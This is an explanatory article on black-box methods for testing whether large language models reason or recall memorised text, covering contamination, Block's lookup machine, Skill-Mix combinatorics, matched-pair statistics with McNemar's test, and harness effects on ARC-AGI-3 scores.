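# Methods for evaluating reasoning in large language models through black-box access

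## What black-box testing is and what it asks about reasoning

Black-box testing of a large language model means studying the model only through its inputs and outputs. The tester sends text to the model, usually through an API (the programming interface a provider offers for querying its model), and reads the text that comes back. The tester does not see the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), the activity inside the model as it works, or its training text.

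Many researchers use black-box testing to find out whether a model that answers a hard question correctly worked out the answer or reproduced something close to text from its training. The output can look the same in both cases. If a logic puzzle and its solution appear on hundreds of websites, a model may give the solution with a tidy explanation even if it could not solve a newly written puzzle.

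### What happens when someone queries a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token across a very large body of text. A user queries the finished model by sending a prompt, which can be a question, an instruction or a whole conversation. The company that runs the service often puts a system prompt before it, with rules about tone and safety that the user may never see. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

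A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token comes up with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A token that scores 2 points higher than another is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 1, and about 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. At any higher temperature, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so a single reply is a weak measurement. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 60 riddles and riddle-like questions at temperature 1, asking each model every question ten times.

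In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked examples or asked the model to think step by step. The intermediate text a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason this text can help. A standard model performs a fixed depth of computation in each pass, but some problems need more steps as they get larger. Writing down intermediate results lets the model continue from where the last pass stopped. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

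Users of these models can often choose how much of this work the model does. OpenAI's developer guide lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none". A reply can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the user pays for and cannot read. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists five levels for Claude models. Most default to "high", but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to "medium", and the level is a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. A test result therefore describes a model at a particular setting. Fascendini and colleagues collected all their replies with extended reasoning switched off, and their figures may not hold for the same models with it switched on.

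### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that outside evaluators can have to a model. With black-box access, evaluators query the model and examine its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities it gives to tokens, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can see all the activations and gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights during training) and can change the model's internal states.

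The boundaries between access levels vary by author. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts seeing the chain of thought as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, a grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its logs and system prompts. For testing reasoning, it is more useful to define grey-box access narrowly, as black-box access plus some extra signal, usually log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of the token and strongly negative when it gives the token a low probability, so a passage the model has memorised tends to have values near 0 throughout. A black-box tester has to estimate these probabilities by sampling repeatedly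 and counting how often each token appears.

White-box access, together with the training data, lets researchers estimate how much each training document influenced a model's answers, which they could not do through an API. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 5 million training documents and two models from the AI company Cohere, which answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases. The answer to a mathematical question almost never did, and a document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others too. This suggests the models had learned a method from the documents. However, the mathematics was simple, and the team had picked tasks on which the models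 already scored at least 80%.

### Four ways to a correct answer

Many definitions of reasoning describe a process that a black-box tester cannot observe. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search from the concepts in the question, through intermediate concepts, to those in the answer, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) draws on a classification of educational objectives and looks for the ability to solve an unseen problem using earlier learning, which is closer to something a tester can check.

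For testing purposes, a model reasons beyond memorised patterns on a class of problems if its accuracy depends on what the problems require, not on how closely they resemble its training text. Such a model should do as well on a new problem as on a well-known one of equal difficulty. It should also change its answer when an edit to the problem changes the correct answer, and keep it when the edit is cosmetic.

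A model can reach a correct answer in several ways. It can recall the exact text if the question and answer appeared together in its training data. It can match the problem to a training problem that differs only in a name or phrase, and reuse that answer. It can fit the new quantities into a known solution method for that type of problem. Or it can apply a general procedure that works step by step from the stated conditions and does not require the problem to be of a familiar type.

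An invented problem makes the differences concrete. Suppose that a popular puzzle site has carried this one for years, with its answer:

> A pump adds 5 litres of water to an empty tank each day. Each night 2 litres leak out. The tank holds 14 litres. On which day does it first fill up?

After each day's pumping the tank holds 5, 8, 11 and then 14 litres, so it fills on day 4. Dividing 14 by the net gain of 3 litres wrongly gives day 5. The problem has the same form as the old puzzle of the snail that climbs a well by day and slips back by night. The standard method is to subtract the daytime gain from the target, divide by the net gain, round up and add 1.

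In the second version only the numbers change. The pump adds 7 litres, the leak removes 3 and the tank holds 27, so it fills on day 6. The third version goes back to the original numbers and adds a rule that the pump is off every third day. The levels on the first seven days are 5, 8, 6, 9, 12, 10 and 13, and the tank fills on day 8.

| Way to the answer | Original (correct: day 4) | New numbers (correct: day 6) | New rule (correct: day 8) |
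|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the exact text | Day 4 | No matching text, so a guess | No matching text, so a guess |
| Matching a near-duplicate | Day 4 | Day 4, carried over | Day 4, carried over |
| Reducing to a known problem | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 4 if the snail method goes in unchanged; day 8 if another known method fits |
| Applying a general procedure | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 8 |

The original problem cannot distinguish between any of the four rows. The new numbers separate the last two rows from the first two. Only the new rule can separate a reduction from a general procedure, and it does so imperfectly, because a solver could treat three days as one block with a net gain of 4 litres and reach day 8 by a slightly longer version of the snail method. None of the versions cleanly separates exact recall from a near-duplicate match. To do that, a tester would reword the original problem and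 keep its numbers.

Wrong answers are also informative. An answer of "day 4" to the third version suggests a stored answer or a stored method, while "day 7" looks more like an arithmetic slip. All these predictions assume that the altered versions are absent from the training data and that the solver makes no slips. How far answers alone can identify a mechanism is a separate theoretical question.

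Real models show the carry-over in the table. Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model had memorised a well-known riddle by giving it the first 40% and asking for the rest word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved it and the less often it solved a near-copy with the trick removed.

### Where researchers draw the line

The four ways are points on a scale. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) describe a range from reciting long passages to reasoning from scratch, with facts and arithmetic somewhere between. When they removed the parts of a model's weights that were most active in recitation, the model got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but its general logical reasoning held up. In that model, at least, arithmetic seems to be closer to memory than logical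 reasoning is.

There is room to disagree about where reasoning begins. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, defines memorisation loosely as learning that involves little generalisation, and acknowledges that there is no clear boundary. Nwadike and colleagues put a middle category, called comprehension, between memorisation and reasoning, and make the boundary depend on the model's history. A model that has seen three school-maths questions of a certain kind may have to reason about the fourth. After ten thousand, it may only need to complete a familiar pattern, though the next question is no easier. On this view, reducing a problem to a known one may or may not count as reasoning, depending on what the model has seen before.

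The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati sets a high bar for what counts as reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He holds this view while accepting that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in 2026. The model could not have recalled the solution, since none existed, but it is unclear how much of its work consisted of combining known methods. Tal Linzen of New York University cares less about the label and asks whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably.

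People may not be a clean standard for comparison either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 46 models with two groups of human participants on common-sense questions about everyday situations. The paper found similar patterns of answers and concluded that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching for this sort of problem. A model that fails an altered puzzle has therefore shown a limit on its reasoning, but people may share that limit.

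### Benchmarks, contamination and the training cutoff

Most evidence about reasoning comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers and a scoring rule. They let researchers compare models on the same problems. Many benchmarks are public, and developers gather training text from the public internet, so test questions or answers can end up in the training data, either exactly or reworded. This is called contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training item that looks different from a test item but teaches enough to solve it. The term covers near-duplicates and some known problems to which a solver might reduce a new one.

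The simplest way to avoid testing a model on problems it saw in training is to use problems written after its training cutoff. This is the date after which, as far as outsiders can tell, no text entered its training data. Providers sometimes publish more than one cutoff date, and testers need the one for training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for example, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, although both fall in June 2026.

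A score earned by recall does not predict performance on new problems, which are mostly what people bring to a model. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Someone looking only at MuSR would have concluded that the model had become better at reasoning, but its accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective to begin with, however, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Scores on the unseen MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points even when the researchers mixed in duplicates at about 4 items in 10,000, the rate they estimated for ordinary training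 data.

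## Theoretical arguments about what answers alone can prove

In principle, any correct answer might come from stored text, however new the question looks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that would answer this way.

### A machine of stored replies

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever someone types. He imagined an hour-long typed conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's lines make sense. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the questioner's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin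 with all three lines so far, and so on.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every line. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. For a black-box tester, this means that no transcript, however long, logically rules out stored replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, the machine's replies would contain evidence that a tester could look for.

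The obvious difficulty with Block's machine is its size. Block estimates that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour of conversation contains about 100 sentences. The machine would therefore have to store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Size matters a great deal to someone testing an actual model, though, because they want to know how that model got its answers with limited storage. Block also suggests that a smaller machine, with some stored conversations and a bag of tricks, might do as well as most people, and this machine is closer to what critics suspect language models are.

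### Counting what a model could have stored

If the possible questions far outnumber the training examples, and a tester picks questions at random, most of them will have no stored answer. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, built a test on this idea. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring (a distracting irrelevance), and 100 topics, such as gardening. The test picks *k* skills and one topic at random. The model must then write a sensible passage on the topic that shows all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. The number of ways to choose five skills is

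$$\binom{101}{5} = \frac{101 \times 100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 79{,}208{,}745$$

With 100 topics, that makes about 7.9 billion possible tasks.

The raw count does not settle the matter, however. Yu and colleagues put the size of RedPajama, a large public training set, at up to 50 billion sentences, which is about six for every task. What matters is how rarely the skills and the topic occur together. After removing 17 common skills, the team estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of the text and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of training passages that match a given task is at most

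$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07$$

At most about 7% of the five-skill tasks have a match in the training text. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, earned full marks on 12% of them under the strictest scoring, counting the best of three attempts. Even if it succeeded on every task with a match, the remaining 5% of tasks, more than a third of its successes, were new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of tasks have a match and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so almost all of its successes were on new combinations.

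These estimates are less reliable than they look. The team checked independence only for pairs of skills, and used RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training text, which is secret. GPT-4 also graded the passages, with spot checks by the researchers. The sample was small too, because the strict scores exclude any of the original 100 combinations that contained a common skill. About 39 in 100 random picks of five skills would remain, so the 12% probably represents about five passages.

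If the estimates hold, verbatim recall can't explain all of GPT-4's successes, but blending templates still could. With five skills and four sentences, at least one sentence must show two skills, so a stock sentence for each skill would not be enough. But 101 skills form only 5,050 pairs. A model with a template for each skill and each pair, with a blank for the topic, would have the parts for all 79 million combinations, though it would still have to join them into a coherent passage. Yu and colleagues found in preliminary work that training a model on example passages raised its score somewhat, and they published only a tenth of the skills and topics to make such training harder.

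The pump puzzle has the same weakness. Using whole numbers up to 1,000 for the pump rate, leak rate and tank size gives hundreds of millions of versions, but one short method solves them all. The same doubt applies to proofs of open problems.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists follow the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) in distinguishing competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be a poor guide to competence, since a student can fail an exam through nerves despite knowing the subject,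 or pass it by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers doubt whether a language model's good results show competence, but accept bad results as evidence that it is missing.

A model can do badly on a test because of how the test is worded. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to reply with 1 or 2. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the replies did. The paper suggests that a model's competence, if it has such a thing, lies in its probabilities, and its performance in its replies to prompts. On that view, a tester whose API withholds log-probabilities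 can observe only the model's performance.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format even though its probabilities favour the correct answer. Limits on output length can also cause failures. Unequal preparation can distort comparisons with people. In a study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

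People can use the distinction to excuse almost any failure by blaming the test. That explanation is convincing only if they identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds.

Good results are misleading when a model reaches the right answers through a shortcut, such as relying on a surface feature that happens to correlate with the correct answers in that set of problems. Quanta Magazine describes work at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models used such shortcuts to do very well on analogy-like visual puzzles. Harder puzzles would not necessarily help, because the same feature may correlate with the correct answers there too.

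### How much one answer is worth

A single result can still shift the odds between two explanations. Suppose a model either has a general method for some type of problem or relies on recall, and a tester gives it an altered version of a known problem. Say that a general method passes 95% of the time, allowing for slips, and that recall passes 30% of the time, through lucky guesses or a stored answer that happens to fit. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a pass is under each explanation:

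$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{general method})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{recall})} = \frac{0.95}{0.30} \approx 3.2$$

The tester multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, one pass makes the general method about three times as likely as recall, a probability of 76%. A failure has a ratio of 0.05 to 0.70, which favours recall by 14 to 1. In this example a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, but only because the general method rarely fails. If an awkward answer format made it fail 30% of the time, and recall's pass rate stayed the same, a failure would favour recall by only 2.3 to 1.

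Ten passes give a ratio of 3.2 to the tenth power, or about 100,000 to 1, only if the ten results are independent under each explanation. Results from ten variants of one template are not independent. Suppose recall's 30% means that the model has a stored method that fits 30% of templates. The model then passes all ten variants if the method fits and fails all ten if it doesn't, so the chance of ten passes by recall is 30%, the same as the chance of one. If the general method's failures also come from the template, for example from a confusing phrase that all ten variants share, the ratio stays at about 3 to 1. In real cases, the ratio usually falls between these two values. A tester learns more from ten problems with different structures than from ten sets of numbers in the pump puzzle.

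Block's machine passes every test, so no number of passes can count against the possibility that a model is such a machine. The counting reply shows that the machine would be too large to exist, which makes its odds before any testing practically zero. The smaller machine with a bag of tricks is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how often it would pass. The 30% pass rate in the example is invented, and for a real model the tester has to justify a figure.

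Choosing between memorisation and a general method to explain a model's answers may also be too simple. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks trained to do modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks formed a general method while they still held memorised answers, and those answers kept making their results on new sums worse until further training removed the memorised answers.

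### Whether a benchmark measures reasoning

Reasoning ability is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of it. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

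The Skill-Mix results include a failure of the first kind. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard for open models but earned full marks on only 6% of two-skill tasks, against 28% for LLaMA-2. At least one of the two tests measured something other than general language ability. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained some models on material similar to the leaderboard's questions.

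Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark designers handle validity, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of them.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The benchmark required a structured answer format, such as JSON, in 21.1% of cases, which can add difficulty of its own. These figures depend a good deal on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged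 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing at one of these conferences.

In their review, Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, as an example. Its creators offered it as a probe of informal reasoning, but a correct answer also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score does not separate the three. Models have done markedly worse on a newly written set of similar problems, probably because GSM8K had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but the further claim that it measures "logical reasoning" needs an argument.

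### Process or ability

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reasoning". In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) define it as the process of selecting rules and applying them to earlier beliefs and current evidence to update those beliefs. On this definition, a system can reason validly and still miss its goal, and it can reach a correct answer without reasoning at all. They call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it behaves like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning mechanism. A perfect zombie, which would match a true reasoner in every circumstance, remains theoretical, but they argue that imperfect ones already exist and that experiments can often be used to distinguish them from reasoners. They do not try to settle whether current reasoning models are zombies.

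*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. If so, no benchmark score could show that such a model reasons, so the paper's argument is very hard to test through black-box access.

Others care about what a system can do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than discounting it because of how they do it. Four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

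Millière and Rathkopf take a position between the two. They don't count a giant table of memorised sums as competence at addition, because it is no use for sums outside the table, but they do count a general algorithm, even if no human adds that way. Block would accept that the algorithm need not be human, since he thought Martians with quite different inner workings could still be intelligent. For Millière and Rathkopf, the process matters because it determines what happens on new cases, and a tester can look for evidence of it by choosing new cases well.

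How a model reaches an answer matters in practice because people want "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a result regardless of what produced it, but many other fields have no such check.

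## Controls and test settings

A model may do worse on an altered problem because it relied on a stored answer to the original. The score may also drop because the altered version is harder or badly worded, because results vary by chance between runs, or because the marking software rejected a correct answer. Each control in a black-box experiment addresses one alternative explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
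|---|---|
| Matched pairs: two versions of one problem that differ only in the feature under test | The two sets of problems differ in some other way |
| Difficulty control: a familiar problem that takes as much work as the altered one | The altered problem is simply harder |
| Comprehension check: a question about the instructions themselves | The model misread the task |
| Human participants on the same items | The item is flawed or confusing for anyone |
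| Repeated sampling | The result is a chance difference between runs |
| Several prompt wordings | The result depends on one phrase |
| Validated grader | The marking is wrong |
| Preregistration: publishing the plan before collecting data | The researchers picked the analysis that gave the most striking result |

### Making the comparison fair

In the pump puzzle, the original and the version with the pump off every third day form a matched pair. The tank fills on day 8 in the second version instead of day 4, so a solver who works day by day also has twice as many chances to make a mistake. To control for this, a tester can keep the original rule and enlarge the tank to 26 litres, which also takes until day 8 to fill. If the model solves this puzzle but fails the one with the new rule, the number of days does not explain the failure. The control is imperfect because the snail method gives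 the answer for the larger tank in one line.

To check comprehension, the tester can ask for the water level on day 3 under the new rule. The correct answer is 6 litres. A model that answers 11 has ignored the rule, while one that answers 6 but still gives day 4 as the day the tank fills has understood the rule but failed to use it. The tester should ask this question in a separate conversation, since it might remind the model to apply the rule.

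Testers can also estimate the difficulty of items by giving them to people, as they have done with altered riddles. If most careful readers also miss the new rule, the wording is probably at fault. The comparison is fair only if people and models get equivalent instructions and practice, as the earlier example of nested sentences showed. Testers should also report who took part and how they summarised the results, because "Humans can solve this" may mean that the average person did or that at least one did.

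Repeated sampling matters because chance alone changes many answers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, in both the original and altered versions. With one run per version, about 16 problems will go from right to wrong and about 16 from wrong to right, even though the alteration has no effect. Ten runs per problem cut the standard error of each problem's success rate from 40 percentage points to about 13.

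Tests also need to vary the wording of the prompt. A tester can write five instructions that mean the same thing, run every item with each, and report the spread in accuracy. If accuracy on the altered items drops with only one of the five, the drop mostly reflects that wording.

### Checking the grader

If the correct answer is day 4, a program that searches a reply for the number 4 will reject "on the fourth day" and may accept a reply that mentions day 4 before settling on day 5. A language model can grade more flexibly but makes other mistakes, such as passing a wrong answer because the explanation sounds convincing. To validate either kind of grader, people mark a random sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts or knowing which model wrote the replies.

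Overall agreement with people is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy. If 90% of replies are correct, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Reporting how often the grader fails correct replies and how often it passes incorrect ones is more useful, with separate figures for the original and altered problems. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both versions, but the grader fails 2% of correct replies to the originals and 10% of correct replies to the altered problems, perhaps because the altered answers come in less familiar forms. If the grader makes no other errors, measured accuracy is 88% on the originals and 81% on the altered problems, and this 7-point drop, due entirely to grading errors, looks like a failure of reasoning.

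Preregistration limits the errors that arise when a tester can drop awkward items, choose among prompts or analyse subsets of the problems. Each choice gives another chance of a striking result. If there is no real effect and someone tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A preregistered plan states the hypothesis, items, rules for excluding data, number of runs and main analysis. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards if they label the results as exploratory.

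### Counting pairs and templates

Matched pairs also need their own statistical test. Suppose a model answers two versions of 100 problems, and its accuracy falls from 90% on the first version to 82% on the second. It gets 78 problems right in both versions, 6 wrong in both, 12 right only in the first, and 4 right only in the second.

Someone who treats the two versions as independent samples would pool the accuracies to get 86% and calculate

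$$z = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 1.6$$

Here *z* is the fall divided by its standard error. The fall would not count as statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires *z* to be beyond about ±1.96. When there is no real effect, *z* is that extreme 5% of the time.

The independent test counts the differences in difficulty between items as noise, even though both versions share them. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs, uses only the 16 items whose result changed. If the alteration made no difference, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so

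$$z = \frac{12 - 4}{\sqrt{12 + 4}} = 2.0$$

The same data now just pass the threshold, but *z* is only an approximation with so few changed items. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, calculated as for 16 tosses of a fair coin, is 7.7%. A careful tester would call this result suggestive and write more problems.

Those problems should come from new templates, because McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another. Suppose the 100 pairs come from 10 templates with 10 sets of numbers each, and the changes within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of pairs is then

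$$\frac{100}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.3} \approx 27$$

The *z* of 2.0 shrinks to about 1.0, which is weak evidence. Generating more numbers for each template hardly helps, because with 10 templates and this correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 33. Statisticians call this clustering. The simplest remedy is to average the change within each template and treat those averages as the data. Repeated runs of a single problem are also a cluster, so ten runs on each of 100 problems should not be counted as 1,000 independent problems.

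### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Even a well-designed set of problems can give very different scores depending on the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and sets its limits. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation.

The first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, showed a few pairs of coloured grids and asked the test-taker to infer the rule that turned one into the other. Each task was unique, and official scores came from private tasks, so a model could not simply recall the answers. Still, in *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues that frontier models probably trained on so many similar tasks that they had less need to adapt to new ones. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt used numbers for the colours and never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet the model correctly named the colours in its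 reasoning. This suggests that the model knew the format well, though it does not show that the model had seen the private tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

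Several of the foundation's design rules are controls. To check that two games are really different, the designers ask whether one program that solves both could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. To rule out lucky wins, they run up to a million random moves and require that these beat no level after the first. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026). The semi-private games go to AI companies' APIs under agreements that the companies will not retain the data.

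The score measures how efficiently a player acts. Reasoning steps do not count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes a larger number $a$, it earns $(h/a)^2$ of the level's credit. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and one that takes three times as many earns 11%. Later levels carry more weight. If the weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, a model that matches the human baseline on the first of six levels and completes no others earns 1/21 of the total credit, or about 5%.

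The average person scores below 100%, because the baseline on each level is a middling human result and slower players lose credit quickly. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, which is compatible with the foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games.

### Two settings and a tripled score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. The best frontier model had scored only 0.5% in March, but 7.8% was still surprisingly low for a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness.

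The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. With this version, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

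This experiment compared the same model on the same games in two harnesses. It gives strong evidence that the low score was partly a memory problem, though the tripling is the joint effect of both changes. The experiment covers only the public games, so the 38.3% and the official 7.8% come from different sets of games as well as different harnesses. Under the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder. Chance or earlier exposure to the public games could explain this.

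ARC Prize now tests some models in two settings. Its standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" uses the company's own memory features, including retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports results from both settings.

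| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,000 | 19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41,000 | 19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,000 | 18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,000 | 17,000 |

Under the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to max added 24 points. It also cut the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. Under the adapter, effort made almost no difference. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". Under the standard harness, heavy reasoning on each turn may have partly made up for what the model had lost from earlier turns.

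OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. According to Constantin, many people then compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

ARC Prize's testing policy partly serves as a preregistration. It specifies a single run with no averaging, which stops testers from choosing the best of several runs but leaves the variation between runs unmeasured. The small differences within the adapter column may therefore be noise. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every run in the table exceeded that limit.

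The gap between harnesses persisted in the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore led Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 points with the provider adapter and by 20.5 points with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

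### The dispute over harnesses

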